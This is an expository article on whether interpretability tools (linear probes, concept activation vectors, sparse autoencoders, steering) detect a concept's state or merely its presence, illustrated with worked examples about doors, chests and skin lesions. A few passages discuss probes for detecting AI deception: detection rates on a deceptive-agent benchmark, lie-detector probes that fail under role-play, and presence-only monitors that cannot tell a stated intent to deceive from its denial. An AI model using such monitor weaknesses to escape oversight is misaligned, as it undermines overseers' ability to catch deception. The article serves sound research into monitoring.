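# Do Interpretability Methods Detect a Concept's State or Only Its Presence?

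## What it means to detect a concept, and what it means to detect its state

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, turns each sentence into long lists of unlabelled numbers, so researchers look for patterns in these numbers that go with concepts people already have, such as "door", "sentiment" or "truth". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept broadly as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts. Its examples include "a dog" and "the colour red".

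Many concepts have an attribute that can take different values. A door can be open or closed, and a review can be favourable or unfavourable. A thing's state is the value its attribute has in a particular text. A method that finds "door" inside a network may not also find the door's state. This is easy to overlook because a detector that responds to every sentence about doors looks successful whether or not it distinguishes open doors from closed ones.

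### Five things a detector might report

Our example is four sentences about a chest, an object from the text-adventure games in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). We assume that the chest has only two positions.

| Sentence | Mentions a chest | A chest exists | Position | What the sentence does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chest is open | yes | yes | open | affirms "open" |
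| The chest is closed | yes | yes | closed | affirms "closed" |
| The chest is not open | yes | yes | closed | denies "open" |
| There is no chest | yes | no | none | denies that a chest exists |

A detector of the topic should respond to all four sentences, and a detector of existence should respond to three. A detector of position should group "closed" with "not open", since they describe the same state. A detector of polarity (whether a statement affirms or denies something) should separate those two sentences.

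The distinction between mention and state also applies to ordinary stories. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts about objects in boxes and trains separate detectors for the objects a text mentions and for where they end up. In one example, the text mentions nine objects, and eight of them are in a box at the end. The ninth, a jar, counts as mentioned but in no box.

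The fifth thing a detector might report is ownership, meaning which object has which state. This question arises only when there are at least two objects. "The chest is open and the door is closed" and "The chest is closed and the door is open" contain the same words but assign the states differently. Researchers call the link between a value and its owner binding. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) illustrates the problem with a list of digits. If a network gave each digit its own vector and added the vectors, then 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would produce the same sum. To preserve the order, the network needs some way to attach each digit to its place.

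The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar distinction between concepts and whole propositions in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the full proposition wouldn't tell us whether the system holds it as a goal or as a belief about the world.

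### Activations, directions, probes and AUC

An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of a network computes for an input, or for one token of it (a word or a piece of a word). A list of *d* numbers is a vector, or a point in *d*-dimensional space, and *d* is often in the thousands. A direction is a vector in the same space. To score an activation along a direction, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. In two dimensions, the activation (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). This score, called the projection, is positive when the angle between the activation and the direction is less than 90 degrees, zero when it is 90 degrees, and negative when it is greater.

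A linear probe is a small classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. To build one for the chest's position, a researcher runs the network on many sentences, stores the activations and labels each "open" or "closed". Without changing the network, a fitting procedure then searches for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w·h + b* is positive for activations *h* labelled "open" and negative for those labelled "closed".

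Li and colleagues did something close to this with two language models, BART and T5. They labelled propositions about the game world, such as "the chest is open", as true, false or unknown, and trained a probe to recover the labels. For T5, the probe got every proposition right for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects, compared with 81.8% for a baseline that always guessed the most frequent final state, without using the network. The probe recovered the complete state of the game in only 53.8% of cases. Word overlap between the text and the propositions cannot explain all of this success, because "You close the chest" makes "the chest is open" false without containing the word "open".

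The usual measure of a detector is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC summarises performance across all possible alarm thresholds, so it does not show how many cases the detector will catch at a given threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

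### Three tools

A concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to the boundary of a linear probe that separates examples of a concept from comparison examples. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) describes the common recipe, which uses examples unrelated to the concept for comparison and fits the probe to activations at one layer. If the probe separates the two sets well, researchers take this as evidence that the model has learned the concept. This is a presence comparison. Fitting the probe to examples of open and closed chests instead would make it a value comparison, and a low score would then mean "closed" rather than "not about chests."

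A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, without the researcher choosing a concept in advance. Its encoder turns the activation into a list of strengths, one per dictionary entry. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the total strength, so that only a few entries are active at once. Some versions instead keep the *K* largest strengths and set the rest to zero. The strengths are usually zero or positive, so an entry has no negative side. Researchers then name an entry by reading the texts that activate it most. Chalmers recounts that an SAE Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Such an entry, with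 its direction and strength, is called an SAE feature.

Steering changes a network's activations while it runs. In the simplest version, a researcher picks a direction *v* and a strength *α*, and replaces the activation *h* with *h + αv*. The direction is often a difference of averages. For refusal, it is the mean activation on prompts that the model refuses minus the mean on prompts that it answers. If adding this direction makes the model refuse more often, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less, then the direction has some causal influence on refusal, which a probe's accuracy cannot establish.

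### How common definitions build in presence

Researchers tend to describe interpretability tools in terms that already assume the tools measure a concept's presence. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines a concept as a characteristic that "may or may not be present in a given input", and an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Most of the evaluations it reviews also test for presence. Detection tests include questions such as "Does this text mention dogs?", and in steering tests a judge scores whether the model's answer includes the concept.

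Other researchers make the same choice. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, think of features as "measuring the presence of individual concepts in the input". *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) trains its classifiers on 1-or-0 labels for whether a concept is present in an image. Even *What is Missing?* (2026), which studies neurons that respond to the absence of a concept, considers only whether a concept is present or absent.

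A researcher can also treat a value such as "open chest" as a concept in its own right, present in some sentences and absent from others. For example, one detection task in the SAE literature is whether a tweet conveys happy sentiment. But if "open chest" is absent, the chest may be closed or there may be no chest. To recover the state, the researcher also needs a detector for "closed chest" and evidence that exactly one of the two detectors responds whenever there is a chest.

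### The minimal pair

The basic test for a value is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in that value. Comparing text about the concept with unrelated text cannot replace this test, because a detector with a perfect score on that comparison can have any score on values. Suppose a detector gives 3 to every sentence about a chest and 0 to all other text. Its AUC is 1 for chest sentences against unrelated text, but 0.5 for open against closed chests, because every comparison is a tie. If the detector instead gives 4 to open chests and 3 to closed ones, both AUCs are 1. If it gives 3 to open chests and 4 to closed ones, the AUC for presence is still 1, but the AUC for "open" is 0.

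Even with a minimal pair, a probe can tell a sentence about an open chest from one about a closed chest by the words "open" and "closed" alone. The sentence "The chest is not open" can test whether the probe relies on these words. A probe that detects the state will group it with the "closed" sentence, while one that detects the word will group it with the "open" sentence.

The context around a pair can also reveal the label. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected true answers from models in their usual assistant role and false answers from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. The role instructions predict the label perfectly in these data, so a probe could succeed without any information about truth. A matched version of the data places the true and false answers after the same role-play instructions. Many of the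 eight existing probes tested failed on the role-play data, particularly in the matched version.

One can also fix the answer and vary the instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) pairs the same factual statement with an honest or a dishonest instruction, and leaves out the statement's last five tokens so the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out true. The right choice between these designs depends on whether the value one wants to read is the truth of the answer or the intention behind it.

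### Three possible failures

If a detector fails on well-made minimal pairs, the network may not encode the value. Its activations for open and closed chests would then not differ in any systematic way, so no method could read the state from them. This is hard to establish because, as Barez and colleagues note, low accuracy may also mean that the probe is too simple. But a more flexible probe may succeed by computing the value itself from other information in the activations. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones.

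Alternatively, the network encodes the value and the method misses it, as probably happens in some vision models. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear probe on the model DINOv3 recovered all nine geometric properties of a single drawn face, with correlations of at least 0.98. With two faces in the picture, a single linear readout could not reliably match properties to the right face. That result alone does not show whether the network lacks the information or the probe misses it. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) tested an earlier model, DINOv2, and found that quadratic probes, which also use products of pairs of activation entries, did almost as well as deep neural networks. The paper concludes that most of the information about which features belong together is quadratic, so a linear probe would miss much of it. In a related result, *Concept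 vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) finds relations between mathematical concepts that a probe can read but the usual averaged vectors cannot.

The remaining possibility is that a method reads the value but cannot control it. Later layers may never use the information the probe picks up, or the network may hold the same information in several places, so changing one copy has little effect. Control therefore has to be tested separately, as Li and colleagues did with stories about beakers of liquid. They took the activations for a story in which the first beaker ends up empty, and replaced the part describing the second beaker with activations from a story in which the second one ends up empty. T5 then wrote instructions consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unaltered stories. This is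 good evidence that the model uses the encoded state, but weaker evidence that steering would work, because swapping whole activations changes much more than adding a single direction does.

The distinction matters to anyone who uses such a detector as a monitor. A detector of presence responds to both "I will deceive the user" and "I will not deceive the user", so an alarm doesn't show which of them occurred. Raising the threshold until the harmless sentence passes may let the harmful one through as well.

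## What a direction in a network can and cannot express

Probes, concept activation vectors and simple steering all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores a concept as a direction among its activations. The idea goes back to word embeddings, an older technique that gives every word a single fixed vector. In those embeddings, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the name in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

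The two ends of a direction could represent opposite values of an attribute, but one end could equally well represent a topic and the other nothing in particular. The examples used to compute the direction largely determine which of these a researcher finds.

### The hypothesis as a formula

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the hypothesis as a sum:

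*h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ*

Here *h* is the activation for a text, each *aᵢ* is a fixed vector, and each strength *zᵢ* is a number that depends only on the text. One strength might record whether the text is a question, and another whether it is about dogs.

The formula doesn't specify how to divide an attribute into features. A door's position could be a single feature with strength +1 for open and −1 for closed, so that the two values point in opposite directions. It could also be two features, "open" and "closed", each with strength 0 or 1, whose vectors can be at any angle to each other.

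Garg and colleagues also distinguish storing a feature linearly from reading it linearly. A linear probe with weights *bᵢ* computes *bᵢ·h*, which by the formula equals *z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + … + zₘ(bᵢ·aₘ)*. Every term except the *i*-th is interference from another feature. A good probe for "cat" therefore has to be nearly perpendicular to the vector for "happy", even if the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular to each other. Because of this constraint, linear reading requires more neurons. If at most *k* of *m* features are active in any text, a non-linear decoder can recover them from a number of neurons that grows like *k* log(*m*/*k*), whereas linear probes need a number that grows roughly with *k*². A linear probe could therefore misread a value even if the network stores it exactly as the hypothesis describes.

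The hypothesis varies from paper to paper. In its strong version, networks represent all their features as directions, and in its weak version, they represent some of them this way. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. They propose that each claim should specify its model, layer, feature and dataset, and whether it means that a linear probe can decode the feature or that the model's later computation uses it.

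### Contrasts such as male and female

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives an influential and precise account of attributes that have two values and matching pairs of words to express them, such as "king" and "queen". It concerns the last step of a language model, where the model compares its activation *λ* for the text so far with a fixed vector *γ(y)*, called the unembedding vector, for each token *y* in its vocabulary. The probability that *y* comes next is proportional to exp(*λ·γ(y)*).

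The contrast male⇒female has a linear representation if *γ*(queen) − *γ*(king), *γ*(woman) − *γ*(man) and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector *g*. Reversing the contrast to female⇒male reverses the sign of *g*. If we know that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are *λ·γ*(queen) − *λ·γ*(king), which equals *α(λ·g)* for some positive *α*. The projection *λ·g* therefore measures the contrast for every such pair of words, up to a scale that depends on the pair. Park and colleagues also prove that adding a suitable vector to *λ* makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing contrasts that can vary independently of this one, such as English against French.

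The projection gives the odds between two royal titles, provided that the next word is one of them. This proviso matters for our question because the projection does not show whether the text calls for a royal title at all. For a text about the weather, *λ·g* still has a value, but the theorem gives that value no meaning.

The account has other limits. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no matching pairs of tokens and that a single pair can differ in several concepts at once.

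### Features and categories

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, a text that is not about an animal can be about anything else. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts. It distinguishes a binary contrast, such as mammal⇒bird, from a binary feature, which indicates whether the output has an attribute.

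Park and colleagues represent a contrast by a direction alone, but they also give a feature's vector a length. Adding the "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "cat", since otherwise the vector would contain something besides "animal". Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector, and all other words must share a lower one. With a suitable choice of origin, these two numbers become some positive *b* and 0. The vector is then scaled so that its squared length is *b*. On this account, the absence of a feature corresponds to zero rather than to a negative value.

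Once vectors have lengths, subtracting them makes sense. The contrast mammal⇒bird is the "bird" vector minus the "mammal" vector. A set of categories corresponds to a polytope, the smallest convex shape that contains all their vectors. This polytope is a simplex (a segment for two categories, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four) if the categories exclude one another and the model can express every probability distribution over them. If three categories lay on one line, moving along it could not change the probability of one without also changing the odds between the other two. In a triangle, moving towards a corner at right angles to the opposite side changes that category's probability and keeps the odds between the other two fixed. An attribute with three values whose probabilities vary freely therefore needs at least two dimensions.

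A further theorem shows that the vector for a general concept is perpendicular to the differences between its subcategories. For example, making a text more about animals should not favour birds over mammals, so the "animal" vector is perpendicular to the difference between the "bird" and "mammal" vectors.

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on the model Gemma-2B, using 593 groups of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each feature's vector from 70% of its words. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words with the feature and 0 for others, the remaining words scored near 1 and random words near 0. Adding the plant⇒animal vector changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.13 on average. It changed those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06 on average, although the change varied across pairs, with a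 standard deviation of 1.22.

These tests cover single tokens at the model's final layer, so they don't directly apply to a phrase such as "closed door". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to multi-token names and earlier layers by learning a linear map from a specific concept at one layer to its more general parent at a later layer.

### Two comparisons

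In practice, researchers often find a direction by subtracting averages. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, define the two ways of doing this. Let *μ₊* be the mean activation over examples of one value, *μ₋* the mean over examples of the opposite value, and *μ₀* the mean over examples without the concept. Then:

- the presence comparison is *μ₊ − μ₀*
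- the value comparison is *μ₊ − μ₋*

For sentiment, "This film is wonderful" supplies the first mean, "This film is awful" the second and "This film lasts two hours" the third.

The value comparison is the difference between two presence comparisons, (*μ₊ − μ₀*) − (*μ₋ − μ₀*), so anything the two values share cancels. Similarly, a contrast in Park and colleagues' theory is the difference between two feature vectors. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) uses this cancellation when scoring pictures of objects, subtracting the vector of an adjective's antonym to remove a common offset.

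*μ₀* is the average of the neutral examples the researcher chose, and unlike in the ideal theory, it need not be zero. Both comparisons also leave out how individual examples vary around their averages. More elaborate tools, such as conceptors, retain some of that variation.

### A door in numbers

Suppose a network adds a vector *a* of length 3 whenever a text involves a door, and encodes the door's position along a perpendicular vector *b* of length 1. It represents an open door as *a + b*, a closed door as *a − b*, a half-open door as *a*, and a text without a door as 0. The lengths give *a·a* = 9 and *b·b* = 1, and *a·b* = 0 because the vectors are perpendicular.

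The open-versus-no-door comparison gives (*a + b*) − 0 = *a + b*. An open door scores (*a + b*)·(*a + b*) = 9 + 1 = 10 along this vector, and a closed door scores (*a + b*)·(*a − b*) = 9 − 1 = 8. We calculate the other rows of the table the same way. For the door-versus-no-door comparison, we average equal numbers of open and closed doors, so the position term *b* cancels, leaving *a*.

| Comparison | Vector | Open | Closed | Half-open | No door |
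|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open vs no door | *a + b* | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Door vs no door | *a* | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Open vs closed | 2*b* | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who has only examples of open doors and unrelated texts would probably set the threshold for "open" halfway between their scores, at 5. The detector would classify those examples correctly but label every closed door open. The same error occurs whenever the squared length of *a* is more than three times that of *b*, because a closed door then scores above the halfway point.

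A threshold of 9 would avoid this error, but the researcher would need examples of closed doors to find it. That threshold would also tolerate little noise. Suppose the activations vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The open-versus-no-door vector still separates open doors from unrelated texts almost perfectly, but its AUC for separating open from closed doors is only 0.81, compared with 0.998 for the open-versus-closed vector.

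In this example, the network encodes the door's position, but the presence comparison barely detects it. Other linear readouts would do better. The vector *a* + 9*b* scores 18 for an open door and 0 for a closed door or no door, so it detects open doors well. A probe could learn a similar vector if its negative examples included closed doors. But we could not tell from a score of 0 whether the door was closed or missing.

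The open-versus-closed vector has a similar limitation, because it gives 0 both for a half-open door and for no door. To tell all four cases apart, we need one measurement for presence and another for value. The scores along *a* and 2*b* are (9, +2) for open, (9, −2) for closed, (9, 0) for half-open and (0, 0) for no door.

The example also shows why opposites can look alike. The cosine similarity between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which for the open and closed doors is 8/10 = 0.8. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared this measure for synonyms and antonyms inside several models. In Pythia, the similarities for synonyms and antonyms differed modestly at the first layer and not at all after that. The models still encoded the relation in particular parts of their activations, so the overall similarity was misleading.

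### Where real networks may differ

In the example, *a* and *b* are perpendicular. If they instead meet at 60 degrees, so that *a·b* = 1.5, the dot product with the open-versus-closed vector 2*b* is 5 for an open door, 1 for a closed door and 0 for no door. Open and closed still differ by 4, but both values are positive, so the sign no longer shows whether the door is open.

Whether two directions count as perpendicular depends on how one measures angles. Stretching the unembedding space and compensating in the activation space leaves all of the model's probabilities unchanged, so the model's output does not determine which measure to use. Park and colleagues therefore choose a measure under which independent concepts are perpendicular, and estimate it from the spread of the unembedding vectors. In Gemma, the predicted right angles between general and specific concepts appeared under this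 measure but not under the ordinary one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Lee and colleagues add that the theory covers only the final layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

Some values do not lie along a line. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, and such curved representations need other tools. But an apparent lack of linear structure can also come from using the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. At first, linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move,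 accuracy rose to 99%.

Opposite values may also lie along different directions. Suppose an open door is *a + b* and a closed door is *a + c*, where *c* is a third perpendicular vector of length 1. Subtracting closed from open gives *b − c*, which still distinguishes the two, scoring the open door +1 and the closed door −1. But someone who knew only *b*, and subtracted it from the open door to close it, would get *a*, which is neither open nor closed. A direction that works for doors also may not work for shops or eyes. With GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, assuming that the difference between two words carries over to other pairs gave the right answer for 75% of the analogies in one test, but under 30% in a larger test.

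A network can encode an attribute separately from its values. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined a model while it answered questions such as "What is the opposite of big?" in several languages. Tens of neurons carried information about either the word in the question or the scale it shares with its antonym, such as size. The word neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the scale neurons were only in the middle layers. Because both antonyms belong to the same scale, a scale neuron identifies the attribute (size) without giving its value (big or small).

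Finally, a value may depend on which object has it. This is the binding problem again. If doors and windows share the position vector *b*, an open door and a closed window add up to the same vector as a closed door and an open window. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) proposes that language models address facts by the order in which a text mentions them. If so, a direction for "open" would be incomplete without the object's position in that order.

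### Geometry from word statistics

Even when the predicted geometry appears, it may have a simpler explanation than the theory. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles and polytopes in Park and colleagues' work turn up almost everywhere, including where they should not. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and because every mammal word is also an animal word, the estimation method can produce right angles by itself. Park replied that he and his co-authors had controlled for this by estimating each vector from a separately chosen subset of the words. With this control, the right angles disappeared when they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words but remained when they left the vectors unshuffled.

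This reply makes it likely that the geometry reflects meaning, but it does not show that the geometry exists because the model needs it. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start from the fact that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other more often than chance predicts. In their model, this association depends only on distance in the hierarchy and falls exponentially as that distance grows. Word2vec, a classic word-embedding method, in effect chooses vectors whose dot products match these associations. Nava and Wyart prove that the main axes of such vectors first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found the same pattern in Gemma's unembedding vectors. Vectors built from their co-occurrence formula alone also came close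 to passing Park and colleagues' test for right angles.

A toy case with two words shows how the same mechanism could produce the door example. Let *p* be the association of "open" with itself and of "closed" with itself, and let *q* be the association between the two words. Vectors with these dot products consist of a shared part with squared length (*p + q*)/2 and an opposed part with squared length (*p − q*)/2. With *p* = 10 and *q* = 8, these are 9 and 1, the squared lengths of *a* and *b*. The opposed part, which distinguishes the two words, shrinks as they appear together more often. *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (2025) found significant co-occurrence for 18 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "strong" and "weak", and for 18 of the 19 pairs derived from them, such as "strongly" and "weakly". If language models learn this pattern, the topic should dominate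 the value in many presence comparisons.

Co-occurrence can also explain shapes that are not hierarchical. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that representations of the months form a circle because how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the season, that affects many other words.

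Given these results, a tidy arrangement of opposites does not by itself show that the model uses it to work out what is true in a text. Nava and Wyart write that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it", although their theory applies directly only to word2vec and leaves out context, which is essential for states. The unembedding vector of "open" is the same in every text, so its geometry can show that "open" and "closed" are opposites, but not whether a particular door is open. That evidence has to come from activations the model computes from the text.

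Word statistics may also affect which facts a linear method can recover. Lee and colleagues review experiments on relations such as that between a country and its capital. A linear map recovered the relation when the two names often appeared together in the training data and failed when they rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models learned both kinds of relation well. A linear method can therefore miss a fact the model has learned, because few texts mention it.

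## Concept activation vectors: how the comparison examples decide what is measured

The choice of comparison examples for a concept activation vector (CAV) determines, often unintentionally, whether the vector measures the concept's presence or its value. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs to explain image classifiers in terms of concepts such as "striped" instead of individual pixels. Its method, testing with CAVs (TCAV), measures how a classifier's decision depends on such a concept.

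### From examples to a score

To find out whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher would:

1. collect pictures of striped things
2. collect comparison pictures, usually at random
3. run both sets through the network and fit a linear probe to the activations at one layer
4. take the CAV *v* from this probe, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the striped examples
5. for each picture of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra score changes as the activation moves along *v*

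The rate of change in the last step is the sensitivity. If *s(h)* is the zebra score for an activation *h*, the sensitivity is ∇*s(h)·v*, where the gradient ∇*s(h)* lists how fast the score changes with each entry of *h*. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity.

Even a random set of pictures produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random comparison pictures, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that each sensitivity adds 1 or 0 to the final count however small it is, so the score can be unstable even when the CAV hardly varies.

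Unlike a projection, the sensitivity measures an effect on the network's output. A TCAV score of 0.9 for "striped" means that moving the activations towards those of the striped examples would raise the zebra score for 90% of the zebra pictures, not that 90% of the pictures contain stripes.

To check the method, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They estimated how much each network relied on the picture by testing it without captions, and the TCAV scores followed this estimate closely. This is good evidence that TCAV can identify which concept a network uses. But "picture" and "caption" are not opposite values of one attribute, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether TCAV can distinguish such values.

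### Random pictures or a rival concept

Kim and colleagues also proposed relative CAVs, which replace the random pictures with examples of a rival concept, such as black hair when the concept is brown hair. The projection onto the resulting vector measures whether a picture is closer to brown hair or black hair. With more than two options, they compare one with all the others together, for example striped textures with dotted and meshed ones.

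Only the relative CAV is built to measure a value, and using a CAV trained against random pictures instead can reverse a conclusion about a class. In the door example, *a* stands for the door and *b* for its position. Suppose a network's score for "closed door" is the projection onto *a − b*. A CAV for open doors against random pictures lies along *a + b*, and (*a − b*)·(*a + b*) = 8, so by TCAV, openness would appear to raise the "closed door" score in every picture. The relative CAV lies along *b*, and (*a − b*)·*b* = −1, which has the correct sign.

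Random pictures remain a common choice for the comparison examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) mentions that contrary concepts could be used, but uses random examples. *ConEx* (2026) takes its comparison pictures from the other concepts in its collection, so what a vector measures depends on whether the collection includes the opposite value. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concept activation vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of non-concept examples, and that earlier work had largely overlooked this dependence.

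Random pictures sometimes happen to include the rival values. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained networks on artificial pictures of shapes, each with exactly one colour. The CAVs for different colours often had negative cosine similarities, so a "red" CAV also encoded "not blue" and "not green". Most randomly chosen shapes have another colour, so comparing red with random shapes is close to comparing red with the other colours. This would not happen with doors, since most random photographs contain no door.

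A better comparison set may not be enough if the classifier is linear. In an example from *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022), the activations for tigers, lions, zebras and cows lie at the corners of a square, with the striped animals at opposite corners. A network can tell the four species apart with straight boundaries, but no single straight line separates the striped animals from the others, so a CAV would miss a value that the network encodes. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region that can have a curved boundary. However, they still define a concept by its presence or absence, and suggest splitting an attribute such as colour into separate yes-or-no concepts.

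### When opposites come out alike

In skin photographs, the choice of comparison pictures can obscure a feature's value. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and built CAVs for features that experts had labelled as regular, irregular or absent, such as the visible blood vessels in a lesion. The CAV classifiers were only 50–65% accurate with random comparison pictures. With pictures labelled "absent" instead, accuracy rose to 60–75%.

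With the "absent" pictures, however, CAVs for opposite values were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. The vector for regular blood vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular vessels, and zero or less with all the others. The pattern disappeared with random comparison pictures. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared comparison set caused it. Their explanation is plausible because "regular minus absent" and "irregular minus absent" both include the change from no visible vessels to visible vessels.

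A similarity of 0.11 is small, and the classifiers were not very accurate, so this experiment alone cannot show how common the problem is. But it does show that plausible results are weak evidence that a vector represents its labelled concept. Irregular features had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. Nicolson and colleagues still decline to interpret the scores, because they doubt that the vectors represent their labelled concepts. A CAV trained on regular against irregular vessels would test more directly whether the model distinguishes the two.

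### Fitting a direction to a quantity

Some attributes vary by degree, and sorting examples into two sets discards much of the information about degree. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) proposed an alternative. The paper studied a network that classifies small patches of breast-cancer slides as tumour or non-tumour. Pathologists give higher grades to tissue with larger cell nuclei, so one of the concepts in the study was the average area of the nuclei in a patch.

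They measured this area in a set of patches, and used least squares to find the vector *v* whose products *v·h* with the activations came closest to the measurements. The vector points towards larger nuclei, and its reverse towards smaller ones. The sensitivity is calculable as before, but the summary score also takes account of its size and of how well the vector fits:

*Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)*

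*R²* is the proportion of the variation in the measurements that the fit explains. Graziani and colleagues then divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, which puts the scores between −1 and 1. Contrast within the nuclei scored 0.25, so more contrast pushed the network towards "tumour". A texture measure called correlation scored −1, so higher values pushed the network towards "non-tumour".

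The fit matters because least squares always returns a vector, even for something the network does not encode. For one shape measure, the Euler coefficient, *R²* was so unstable that the vector may have been random. The measure's TCAV score still appeared to differ from chance (*p* = 0.01), but its *Br* score did not (*p* = 1.0). Measuring *R²* on new patches is best because when activations have more entries than there are patches, least squares can usually match any list of numbers exactly.

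Regression concept vectors are an early method for reading graded values. They share a limitation with relative CAVs, since *v·h* gives an area even for a patch that contains no nuclei.

### Other concepts, positions and layers

Even with the right comparison, a CAV can also capture other properties that vary with the value. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. In one version of their artificial pictures, only triangles could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was irrelevant to that class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test pictures, so it probably did not rely on red. Similarly, if most irregular blood vessels in a dataset occur in large lesions, a CAV for irregularity may partly measure size.

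A CAV can also depend on where an object is in the picture. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on the left, the resulting CAV represented stripes on the left rather than stripes in general. Such a vector could miss a value when the object moves, but it can be useful when a picture contains several objects. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from chance. Position-specific vectors may therefore help show which object has which value, as long as the objects stay in known places.

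The layer also affects what a CAV measures. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding one at an earlier layer has exactly the same effect, for every input, as adding the other at a later layer. They prove that this is possible only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a periodic function whose period is the earlier CAV. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition for a particular concept.

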